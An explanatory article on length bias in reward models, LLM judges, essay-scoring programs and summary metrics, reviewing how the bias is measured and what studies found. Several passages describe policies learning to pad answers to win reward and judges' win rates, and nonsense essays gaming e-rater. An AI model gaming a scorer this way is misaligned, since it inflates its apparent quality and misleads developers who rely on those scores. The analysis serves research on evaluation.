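# Length bias in learned reward models and automatic judges

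## What is length bias, and how is it measured?

Length bias is the tendency of an automatic scorer to prefer one of two equally good answers because of its length. The scorers are language models that developers use in place of people to grade other language models' answers, mainly because people are slow and expensive. AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, lists a price of $300 for a thousand comparisons by human annotators and $13.60 for a thousand by OpenAI's GPT-4.

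These grades determine which kinds of answer a model learns to give during training and how models rank on benchmarks. If the scorer rewards length itself, training teaches the model to pad its answers, and wordy models rank higher without being more useful.

*BiasScope* (2026), a paper on finding biases automatically, defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter text regardless of the content's quality. Most of the research concerns the preference for longer answers, which many papers call verbosity bias.

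### How a machine scores an answer

The basic data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking the better one. The label often comes from a person, but not always. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets that are labeled in different ways. Human annotators labeled the pairs in WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions. In the Stack dataset, which draws on technical question-and-answer sites, the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD has no human labels. Its creators had a model write a deliberately worse answer, for instance by telling it to be unhelpful.

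A reward model learns from thousands of such pairs to give any answer a single number. Write R(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The usual way to connect scores with labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the strengths of two competitors into the odds that one beats the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / (exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂))

The right-hand side depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the probabilities it assigns to the labeled winners as high as possible. Suppose a reward model adds one point for an extra hundred tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), whatever those tokens contain. It then in effect predicts that people would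 choose a copy of an answer padded with a hundred tokens over the original about 73% of the time.

The reward model learns whatever features of the text help predict the label, since no term in the formula represents quality. When longer answers won more often in the data, token count is one of those features.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two, and it needs no preference pairs. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) used a typical prompt in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. The model receives the question and both answers, with instructions to act as an impartial judge and give an explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. Judges are often sensitive to which answer comes first, so Saito and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a draw.

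Benchmarks turn these verdicts into a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. For each instruction in its set, AlpacaEval pairs the tested model's answer with a fixed reference model's answer, shuffles the order, and has the judge pick the better one. It then averages the results, counting identical answers as half a win for each model. Any bias in the judge therefore affects the win rate, and developers can raise their model's win rate by giving its answers any trait the judge rewards.

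Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to use in training. It starts from an SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning), which has already learned to imitate good example answers. The model in training goes by the name of the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely; in most early work that algorithm was proximal policy optimization, or PPO. An unrestrained policy may drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the quantity it maximizes includes a deduction for drifting, the KL penalty:

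R(x, y) − λ · KL(policy, SFT model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the SFT model, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Singhal and colleagues set λ to 0.04 in their standard runs, so a gain of 0.4 in reward offsets 10 units of divergence. The penalty has no explicit length term. If longer answers receive higher rewards, the objective favors them until the added penalty exceeds the extra reward.

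Later training methods change parts of this setup. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the others. A verifiable reward comes from a rule or a test, such as checking the final answer to a math problem. A rubric reward is the weighted share of listed criteria that a judge says an answer meets.

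### Correlation, cause and unwarranted preference

Saying that a scorer favors long answers can mean three things that differ in strength. It may mean only that length and score are correlated. It may mean that length causes higher scores, so that lengthening an answer and changing nothing else would raise its score. Or it may mean that the higher score is unwarranted because the longer answer is no better. Only the third is length bias, and much of the evidence in the field is direct evidence only of correlation.

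Saito and colleagues had one model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers in pairs. When the word counts differed enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The researchers did not call this a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

Measuring whether length causes higher rewards, rather than just correlating with them, requires an intervention. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) define the causal effect of length as the average difference in reward between a long and a short version of the same answer that are otherwise identical. No dataset contains such pairs, so they had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to be longer or shorter. But GPT-4o also makes other changes, such as correcting typos, that may raise the reward. To account for this, the researchers turn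 a short answer into a long one, turn that back into a short one, and compare the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Both have been through GPT-4o, so the effects of the other changes should cancel.

They tested the method on a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. A classifier that rates film reviews as positive or negative should not give different ratings because of a review's length. They selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. Simply comparing the average ratings of long and short reviews then showed a growing "effect" of length, while the double rewrite kept the estimate near zero. When they applied both methods to several highly ranked reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger length effects than the double rewrite, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of simple comparisons.

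The method does not fully support that claim for length in general. The cancellation works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions. Fixing typos probably meets that condition. Changes in length are less symmetrical, because the rewriter may drop a fact when shortening an answer and add one when lengthening it. Still, the finding is a good reason to distrust any estimate that only compares long answers with short ones.

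Even a clean causal effect of length on scores doesn't establish that the scorer is at fault. Saito and colleagues contrast length with attributes such as gender or race, which should play no part in a fair decision. Verbosity should count when someone evaluates an answer, since a reader may want the extra detail or may have to read through text they don't need. To show that a preference is unwarranted, a researcher needs an independent standard of quality, either human labels or pairs of answers constructed to be equally good. The common measures differ mostly in which standard they use, if any.

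### How often the longer answer wins

The simplest measure is the share of pairs in which the scorer picks the longer answer. AlpacaEval computes it over pairs whose answers differ by more than 30 characters. The share ranges from 0.59 to 0.79 for its listed LLM judges and is 0.64 for its human annotators on the same kind of data. Compared with the human figure, the judges' preference for longer answers seems less strong than it does from their figures alone.

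The share of pairs in which a scorer picks the longer answer is not enough to show length bias, because it depends on which answers are in the pairs. If the longer answer is better in 70% of them, a perfect scorer picks the longer one 70% of the time. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the difference between judges and human annotators on the same pairs. Across twelve judges and seven languages, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%.

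The average gap of under five points varies with the difference in length. On overall quality, judges and people differed by −0.2 points when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, and by 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. A benchmark of answers with near-equal lengths would have shown almost no gap. Mikhailov and colleagues add that length and content vary together in their pairs, so even the excess over human choices does not isolate an effect of verbosity. A single annotator labeled each pair and a second person only reviewed the work, so the human figure also reflects an unknown amount of individual taste.

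The same count can be applied directly to the labels, without a scorer, to describe the training data. Singhal and colleagues found that always choosing the longer answer would match the label 55.7% of the time for WebGPT, 59.6% for Stack and 63.1% for RLCD, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These modest imbalances indicate how much a reward model could gain from attending to length, but not how much it actually does.

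### Correlation across prompts and within one prompt

Reward models produce numeric scores, so researchers can correlate the scores with token counts. The correlation ranges from −1, where longer answers always score lower, to +1, where they always score higher. The difficult part is choosing which answers to include.

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early paper on length bias in RLHF, plots score against length for 4,000 answers from an SFT model and finds a strong correlation. Such a plot mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts, unless all the answers respond to the same prompt. If the prompts that call for long answers are also the ones that get high scores, length and score will correlate even if the scorer doesn't reward length.

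An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 20 | 2.0 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 40 | 1.5 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 60 | 1.0 |
| How does a vaccine work? | 220 | 5.0 |
| How does a vaccine work? | 240 | 4.5 |
| How does a vaccine work? | 260 | 4.0 |

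Within each prompt, the correlation between length and score is −1, with the score falling by half a point for every additional 20 tokens. When all six answers are pooled, the correlation is +0.91, which looks like a severe preference for long answers. This is called Simpson's reversal. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) gives the classic form, in which one method beats another in every case but loses in the total. Pooling can also hide a bias. If hard problems get long answers that mostly fail, the pooled correlation may be zero or negative even for a reward model that favors the longer answer to every problem.

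The within-prompt figure is the one that matters for training, because training changes a policy's answers but not the prompts it receives. The reward model in the table would therefore train the policy to give shorter answers. The Bradley–Terry formula provides another reason to use the within-prompt figure. It uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding five points to the score of every answer about vaccines would not change any prediction. Preference pairs therefore don't determine the general level of scores for a prompt, and a pooled correlation depends heavily on that level.

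Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each input, correlated length with reward within each set of eight, and averaged the correlations over inputs. This removes differences between prompts but does not establish that length affects the reward, since the longest of eight answers may also be the most complete. The correlation measures how closely scores track length, not how much reward each extra token adds. A reward model that added a hundredth of a point per hundred tokens could show a correlation near 1 if the answers differed in little else. Whether padding is worth the KL penalty depends on the slope, in points per token.

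### The accuracy gap

Labeled data allows a more precise test. Researchers can split the pairs by whether the label favors the longer or the shorter answer, then measure the difference in the scorer's accuracy between the two groups. Other things being equal, a scorer that ignores length should be about equally accurate on both. A scorer that favors long answers will be more accurate on the pairs where the label also favors the longer answer.

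A hypothetical judge compares 200 pairs of answers. In 100 of them the longer answer is better, and the judge gets 90 right. In the other 100 the shorter answer is better, and it gets 60 right. Its overall accuracy is 75%, which looks respectable, but the accuracy gap between the two groups is 30 percentage points.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of pairs, as the same judge shows when the proportions change:

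| Pairs where the longer answer is better | Overall accuracy | How often the judge picks the longer answer | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 80% | 30 points |
| 50% | 75% | 65% | 30 points |
| 20% | 66% | 50% | 30 points |

In the top row, the judge picks the longer answer exactly as often as the labels do, so comparing preference rates would show no bias. Yet it gets 40% of the pairs wrong where the labels favor the shorter answer, and errors in the other direction balance these out. In the bottom row, the judge picks the longer answer in half the pairs, far more than the 20% that the labels support, even though an even split looks neutral.

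Saito and colleagues introduced this measure for LLM judges, adapting it from research on fairness in machine learning, where the two groups are usually groups of people. They use an equivalent formula, the error rate where people chose the shorter answer minus the error rate where they chose the longer one. A positive value means a bias toward longer answers, and a negative value means a bias toward shorter ones. On conversations from a public set of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, they obtained 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to judges of answers about images. On one benchmark, GPT-4o had an overall accuracy of 66.5% and a gap of 32.9 points.

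Saito and colleagues' measure records which answer is longer but not by how much, so it can be near zero for a judge whose accuracy changes with the size of the difference. They acknowledge this weakness and recommend plotting the judge's agreement with people against the difference in length and reading the plot together with the measure.

Two other problems are more fundamental. Zou and colleagues treat human annotators as unbiased, which their calculation requires. If the annotators sometimes chose padding, a judge that ignored the padding would lose accuracy on the pairs where the label favors the longer answer, and its gap would be negative even though its judgments were correct. The two groups of pairs may also differ in difficulty. If longer answers are generally better, the pairs where a shorter one wins may well be close calls, and any judge makes more mistakes on close calls.

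Zou and colleagues measured a second gap by splitting the pairs by which answer was more informative, meaning that it went further beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts or examples. For GPT-4o that gap was 59.0 points, far larger than the one for length, and it was still 44.6 points among pairs of nearly equal length. This measurement is slightly circular because GPT-4o also decided which answer was more informative, but it suggests that some of what looks like a preference for length is a preference for apparent detail, correct or not.

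### Signed preference on controlled pairs

Researchers can avoid relying on labels for natural answers by building controlled pairs, in which two answers have the same content and correctness but different lengths. The right verdict is a tie, so a consistent preference for the longer or shorter answer suggests length bias.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which a model expanded a base answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts. A judge's score is the share of pairs where it prefers the longer answer minus the share where it prefers the shorter. For example, a judge that chooses the longer answer in 25 pairs, the shorter in 5 and a tie in 20 scores +0.40. The five judges ranged from +0.44 for Meta's open model Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts, which is weak evidence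 that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers shorter answers, but the positive scores at the other end of the range are hard to attribute to chance.

The score's sign is informative but easy to get wrong. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so counting verdicts by position would have mixed a preference for length with a preference for the first answer. Soumik instead recorded whether each verdict favored the longer answer. A score of zero is ambiguous because it can come from 50 ties or from 25 confident verdicts each way.

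A judge that always preferred the short version might be penalizing filler or penalizing length itself. To tell these apart, Soumik added 25 pairs that each compared a complete answer with the same answer cut to roughly 40% of its length, so that the longer one was better. All five judges usually chose the complete answer, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00.

How well the controlled pairs match in everything but length depends on the people and models that make them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double-rewrite method to produce wordier versions of answers to 100 user questions. In their sample pair, on the benefits of exercise, the short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordy one is worse prose, but it also mentions jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol,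 so a judge could prefer it for its content rather than its length.

To guard against this, Bharadwaj and colleagues also had three annotators vote on each pair. They report how often a model favors the altered answer and how often its choice contradicts the human majority. The models favored the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. We can conclude little from that rate alone, because the neutral point for any measure of this type is the rate at which people make the same choice.

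### Why zero is not the natural target

A scorer that agrees with people who tend to prefer longer answers must also tend to prefer them, so a length correlation of zero does not show that a scorer is fair. If people choose the longer answer in 64 of 100 pairs, a judge that matches them on every pair also chooses it in 64. A judge that chooses it in only 50 must disagree with them on at least 14 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, for which the ideal rate of favoring a feature is close to the human rate.

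In AlpacaEval's data, a rule that always picks the longest output matches the majority of human annotators 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as a single human annotator matches the majority of the others (65.7%). The AlpacaEval developers take this as a sign that the annotators may themselves be biased. They advise against judges that prefer the longer answer in more than about 70% of cases, a limit that is somewhat above the human rate and still allows a clear preference for length.

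Reducing a reward model's dependence on length can make it less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes experiments in which Bu and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence in two ways, by balancing the training data and by separating length from the rest of the score. Both methods lowered the correlation between length and score, but they also lowered overall accuracy in predicting human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer.

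## Why do essay scores rise with essay length?

Builders of automatic essay graders faced the conflict between ignoring length and agreeing with people about fifty years before reward models existed. They fitted their programs to the grades of human readers, who tended to grade long essays higher, and a program could reproduce much of that pattern by counting words. Testing researchers still disagree about how far the readers were right to prefer long essays.

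### Page's proxies

In 1966 Ellis Page showed that a computer could grade essays roughly as teachers did. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) reports that his program measured 32 features of 276 essays by high school students. The best weighted sum of those features had a correlation (multiple R) of 0.65 with the average human grade. Squaring that correlation shows that the features explained 42% of the variance in the human grades, so the program's total squared error was 42% smaller than if it had given every essay the average grade.

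The program graded essays using features it could count, without interpreting what the essays meant. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Page called the intrinsic qualities that interest a human judge "trins" and the countable approximations of them "proxes". Apt word choice, for example, is a trin. A 1960s computer could not measure it, but could calculate the proportion of a student's words that were missing from a list of common words, which is a prox. Regression on the human grades then determined the weight of each prox.

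The 1967 paper used 30 proxes to predict teachers' judgments of 272 essays, with a multiple R of 0.71. Essay length correlated only 0.32 with those judgments, compared with 0.51 for average word length, yet length received the largest weight of all 30 proxes. This is probably because several proxes measured vocabulary and split the weight for it, while length added information the others lacked. Page also compared the program with four human judges on 138 essays that had not been used to fit it. All ten correlations between pairs of graders fell between 0.44 and 0.61, and the program's did not stand out from the humans'.

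A reward model rests on the same principle, except that it finds its own proxes.

### How e-rater handled length

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL test of English for foreign students, began using the grading program e-rater in 1999. Its developers left out direct measures of length because the scoring guides for human readers do not list length as a criterion. Even so, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) found in *Beyond Essay Length* that an early version explained little of the variation in human scores on TOEFL essays beyond what length predicted.

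*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports a finding from Chodorow and Burstein's work that a model using only the number of words and its square explained 53% of the variance in human ratings. The squared term allows the benefit of each additional word to shrink as essays get longer. A later version of the automated scorer e-rater improved on the early one and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of the vocabulary. Chodorow and Burstein also compared test takers whose native languages were Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. Scores from human readers and the later e-rater showed the same pattern of differences between these groups even after controlling for length, so the similarity between the two sets of scores was not due to length alone.

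These results undermine the usual argument for a grading program, which is that it agrees with human graders about as often as they agree with each other. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, note that a program that measures only length agrees with human graders almost as often but is clearly not valid. They designed the features of V.2 to be relatively independent of length.

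For grammar, usage, mechanics and style, the program counts errors. A long essay offers more opportunities for errors, so V.2 divides each count by the number of words. Many essays have no errors of a given kind, which would give the rates an awkward distribution, so the program first adds one to every count and then takes a logarithm:

feature = log((errors + 1) / words)

Adding one to the error count means that the error rate still depends partly on length. An error-free essay of 150 words gets a rate of 1/150, and one of 450 words gets 1/450. The longer essay therefore counts as three times cleaner, although neither contains a mistake. Attali and Burstein mention this difference but keep the formula because it gives the features a roughly normal distribution.

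Two other features also reflect essay length. V.2 divides an essay into discourse elements, such as a thesis statement, main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion. The organization feature compares these elements with those of a minimal five-paragraph essay, giving no credit for main points beyond the third. The development feature is the average length of an element. Multiplying the number of elements by their average length gives roughly the length of the essay. These two features generally have the largest weights in the scoring model.

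Les Perelman, a writing scholar at MIT, made this a main argument against machine grading. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he reports that ETS researchers later found organization and development so closely related to total word count that they could substitute the word count for both. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite evidence from a US national writing test that standard e-rater models gave length even more weight than human raters did. A program fitted to human grades can therefore exaggerate the graders' preference for length.

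Page had already considered the objection that a shrewd student could supply the proxes without the qualities behind them. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes an extreme test of this objection. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates wrote a program that turns a few keywords into a nonsense essay full of rare words, with sentences such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to e-rater through a practice website for the GRE, a graduate admission test, and all scored between 4 and 6 out of 6. Sixteen received a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long.

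Perelman reached that length by shuffling together the paragraphs of two nonsense essays on the same keywords, so the extra words could not have improved the argument. They also added paragraphs and rare vocabulary, so the test does not isolate the effect of word count. It does show that e-rater could give its top score to long, meaningless essays. ETS researchers have since built a filter that flags the generator's output. Perelman answers that no student could have used the generator in an exam anyway, and that the filter will probably miss students who pad their essays and memorize rare words. On the real GRE, a human reader also scores each essay, which limits how much such tricks can raise a score.

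### The SAT dispute

Human graders have also been accused of rewarding length. In March 2005 the SAT, the American college admission test, introduced a 25-minute essay. Two trained readers each scored it from 0 to 6, and their scores were added together. Perelman soon complained that the test encouraged wordiness, and told a reporter that anyone who graded the essays by length without reading them would be right more than 90% of the time.

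The claim rested on a small number of scored essays that the test's owner, the College Board, used to train its readers. Essays chosen to illustrate each score may well be clearer cases than typical essays. *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, by the College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, therefore examined 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. Word count and score had a correlation of 0.62, and a regression using unrounded figures found that word count accounted for 39% of the variance in scores. Across the six essay questions, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.68, or from 32% to 46% of the variance. Given the spread of lengths and scores in the sample, an additional hundred words went with about 1.3 more points on the combined scale, which runs from 2 to 12.

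Kobrin and colleagues conclude that essay length and score are related, but much less strongly than critics had claimed. However, a correlation is a different measure from the share of scores predicted correctly, and that share depends on how large an error still counts as correct. Scores predicted from word count were typically off by about 1.4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a grader who looked only at length would give the exact score to about 29% of the essays, come within one point for 73%, and come within two points for 93%.

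Perelman's figure is therefore plausible only if a miss of two points counts as right. That tolerance has some basis, since two points on the combined scale correspond to one point on a single reader's scale, and the College Board called in an expert only when its two readers differed by more than one point. But knowing the length adds little to a guess at that tolerance, because a grader who gave every essay a 7, the average score, would also come within two points about 86% of the time.

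Some readers in the study seem to have responded to how long an essay looked. Essays that reached the second page of the answer sheet scored 7.4 on average, and the rest scored 5.3. Most of this gap reflects word count, but after Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for that, the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5. Large handwriting or wide spacing can carry an essay onto the second page without adding words. Reaching the second page had only a small effect on scores overall, explaining another 1.5% of the variance.

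The College Board defends the correlation by arguing that a writer needs a certain amount of space to develop a point of view, and that readers properly take this into account. Kobrin and colleagues cite a 220-word essay that received 11 points and a 329-word essay that received a perfect 12 as evidence that length is not essential, but two examples cannot settle what explains an average trend. The researchers recommend a better test, in which readers grade essays that share a topic and examples and differ only in length. Researchers now use controlled pairs like these to test LLM judges.

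### The effect of the time limit

Perelman later argued that the correlation comes mainly from the kind of test. The evidence combines several College Board studies, including the one by Kobrin and colleagues, with writing assessments that Perelman gave at MIT. The share of variance that length and score have in common falls as students get more time:

| Time allowed | Variance shared by length and score | Equivalent correlation |
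|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| 1 hour | About 20% | About 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |

Perelman also cites a study of untimed essays for a psychology course, with a limit of 1,250 words, in which grade and length shared only 1.7% of their variance (a correlation of about 0.13).

Perelman argues that students who have 25 minutes to write about something they have hardly considered differ mainly in how much they can write, while students with more time or a familiar subject differ in what they have to say. This is plausible, but the tests being compared had different students and graders, and the assignments differed in more than time. Course papers usually have a required length. If every student writes between 1,100 and 1,250 words, length can hardly correlate with score, even if the graders would have rewarded an extra thousand words. Perelman notes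 that almost all writing outside such tests stays within a specified range, so some of the decline in the table probably reflects these limits rather than fairer grading.

Whichever explanation is right, the correlation between length and score depends on the assignment as well as the grader. The same readers' scores could have a correlation with length of 0.7 on one task and 0.1 on another, even if their standards stayed the same.

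### Does length belong to writing skill?

Fleckenstein and colleagues give two possible explanations for the correlation. Length may be an appropriate heuristic, since developing an argument takes words and good writers produce more of them in the time available. Or length may bias readers into rewarding the amount of text itself. The researchers tested these explanations by analyzing existing scores and running an experiment, and the results of the two seem to conflict.

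The analysis used 2,389 essays by eleventh-year students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to discuss in English whether a teacher's rapport with students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Trained ETS readers scored the essays from 0 to 5. The researchers also built a single measure of each student's English proficiency from their English grade, reading and listening test results, and answers to questions about their confidence in writing English.

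More proficient students tended to write longer essays (a moderate correlation of 0.36), but this explained only part of the effect of length on scores. Controlling for proficiency reduced the standardized coefficient of length from 0.59 to 0.41. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. Among students of equal measured proficiency, an essay about 82 words longer scored about 0.3 points higher.

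Fleckenstein and colleagues read this as a possible sign of bias but acknowledge that their measure of proficiency is incomplete. It covers reading, listening, grades and confidence but has no separate writing test. A student who can plan an argument quickly and support it with examples would write a longer and better essay than a classmate with the same listening score. Much of the additional 24% of variance that length explains could therefore reflect writing skill. The result shows that length is more than a sign of general English ability, but it does not establish bias.

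For the experiment, the researchers chose 45 of the essays so that length and expert score were unrelated. There were five essays for each combination of three scores (2, 3 and 4) and three lengths (short, medium and long, with cutoffs near 260 and 320 words). They used only essays on which both ETS readers had agreed. Then 84 trainee teachers with no experience of grading such texts each rated nine essays, one from each combination, using the same scoring guide as the experts. The teachers' average ratings were as follows:

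| Expert score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainee teachers gave longer essays lower ratings, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The difference was largest among the weak essays, where short ones received 0.84 points more than long ones. Among essays with an expert score of 3, length made no significant difference.

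The trainees' ratings show a bias against length only if the expert scores measure quality correctly. If the experts gave long essays some undeserved credit, a short essay they scored 3 must be better in other respects than a long essay they scored 3. A teacher with no length bias would then rate the short essay higher, which is the pattern in the table. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish trainees who penalize length from experts who reward it. The accuracy gap for LLM judges has the same weakness, because it relies on human labels being unbiased.

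Fleckenstein and colleagues find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained readers, and conclude that the experts' preference for length is at least partly appropriate. But training does not clearly reduce that preference, since two earlier studies they cite found slightly stronger correlations between length and score among experienced raters than among novices. Experienced raters may have learned to recognize well-developed arguments, or to use length as a shortcut that usually works.

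The researchers also suggest why the trainees might have had different standards. Many language teachers think writing well in a foreign language mainly means avoiding mistakes, and a longer text usually contains more of them. German students often get 90 minutes for an essay in class, so the trainees may have underestimated how hard it is to write 350 words in 30. Teachers also grade many kinds of text, including e-mails, where brevity is an advantage. If these explanations are right, length is part of writing skill for some tasks and irrelevant or harmful for others.

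Grading different aspects of writing separately might show where length matters. In one study of primary school pupils that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, text length correlated at 0.62 with ratings of content but only 0.09 with ratings of grammar and spelling. We would expect this if raters reward length because longer texts contain more content. *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008) found less separation. Raters gave TOEFL essays six separate scores and an overall one, and these scores correlated highly with each other, largely because essay length influenced all of them.

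### Neural and language-model graders

Neural graders learn features from the text of graded essays instead of relying on features that people choose, such as word count. In *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, Jeon and Strube (2021) investigated whether these graders learn to use length anyway. Most research on essay scoring uses ASAP, a public collection of American students' answers to eight prompts. The correlation between length and human score averages 0.70 in ASAP, compared with 0.59 in a collection of TOEFL essays.

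Jeon and Strube made a small change to a simple neural grader. The original grader reads an essay word by word, produces a list of numbers for each word, and averages these lists to represent the essay. This divides the sum of the lists by the essay's length, which removes much of the information about length. Jeon and Strube instead divided the sum by the average length of all essays on the same prompt. An essay of half the average length then gets a representation about half as large, so the grader can easily detect that it is short.

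On ASAP, this change raised the grader's agreement with human scores from 0.736 to 0.766, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. More elaborate neural graders from earlier papers had reached 0.764. On the TOEFL essays, accuracy barely changed, from 64.2% to 64.0%. Jeon and Strube suggest that the earlier graders may have done well on ASAP partly because length and score are strongly linked in that collection.

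Their results for individual prompts make this explanation less convincing. About 70% of the average gain on ASAP comes from prompt 8, where agreement rose from 0.536 to 0.706, and they single out this prompt for its rather low correlation between length and score. On five of the other seven prompts, the gain was under 0.01 or absent. If the change worked by exploiting the correlation, it should have helped most where the correlation was strongest.

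ASAP is also a poor guide to essay grading in general. Perelman points out in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* that four of its eight sets are short responses that readers scored only for content, such as a list of the obstacles to docking airships at the Empire State Building. A student who names more obstacles writes a longer answer and deserves a higher score, so a high length correlation in these sets is not evidence of bias.

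Jeon and Strube also added information about length to a grader built from XLNet, a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Agreement on ASAP barely changed, from 0.766 to 0.767. The model may have already been able to infer length, or it may have had better evidence of quality to rely on. When the researchers added information about content, by comparing an essay's vocabulary with that of low-, middle- and high-scoring essays, agreement on ASAP rose to 0.786 and accuracy on the TOEFL essays rose from 71.9% to 72.8%.

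The newest graders are general-purpose language models that receive instructions instead of being fitted to thousands of graded essays. Li and Ng (2024), in *Automated Essay Scoring*, describe a zero-shot setting, where the model gets the essay and the scoring guide but no graded examples, and a few-shot setting, where it also gets a few essays with their scores. A zero-shot grader cannot learn a preference for length from essay scores the way Page's program or e-rater could. It may still learn one from human preferences between answers, which developers use to train most chat models.

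The scoring guide can also lead graders to favor longer essays. In the guide Li and Ng reproduce for one ASAP prompt, essays with "very minimal support" get a 1 and those with "fully elaborated reasons with specific details" get a 6. Elaboration takes words, so even a grader that applied this guide perfectly would tend to give longer essays higher scores. But the guide does not reward every kind of length. Li and Ng's sample essay, a letter about the benefits of computers, uses the phrase "so as you can see" three times and keeps restating that computers help people. It received a 3 because it names social networks and other websites without explaining how computers improve access to entertainment.

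## How did length affect summarization and translation metrics?

Automated essay graders learned their preference for length from human grades. The standard metrics for machine-written summaries and translations had length effects without learning from grades. They count the words that an output shares with a reference, a summary or translation written by a person. Dividing that count by the length of the reference favors long outputs, and dividing it by the length of the output favors short ones.

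### Recall, precision and F1

The usual metric for summaries is ROUGE. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defines its basic version as recall, the share of the reference's words or word sequences that also appear in the summary. Precision is the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference, and F1 combines the two. For m matching words, a summary of c words and a reference of r words:

recall = m / r

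precision = m / c

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) = 2m / (c + r)

Suppose the reference has 20 words:

| Summary length | Matching words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 40 words | 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Adding text to a summary cannot lower its recall, so a system that copied the whole article would score very well. Precision has the opposite flaw, since a summary of one matching word scores a perfect 1.

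F1 is not neutral to length either. The last form of the equation implies that an extra word raises F1 on average if its chance of adding a match is greater than half the current F1. In the example, the long summary has 30 more words than the short one and 6 more matches, or one match for every five added words. That rate is exactly half of 0.40, so F1 stays the same. If 8 of the 30 words had matched, F1 would have risen to 0.47, even though the added text was less than half as precise as the original ten words.

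### Why early shared tasks fixed the length

In the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), research groups summarized the same news articles and compared results. The US standards agency NIST ran the conferences and set a maximum summary length. *DUC 2004* limited a summary of a group of articles to 665 bytes, or roughly 100 words. NIST cut off anything beyond the limit and gave no bonus for a shorter summary. *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* kept these rules but set the limit at 250 words.

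NIST justified the limit by explaining that an application with a fixed amount of space cannot use extra text, and that a shorter summary wastes some of the space. The limit also made the choice between recall, precision and F1 almost irrelevant, because all three rank summaries of an article identically when the summaries have the same length and only the number of matches varies. DUC could therefore use recall alone.

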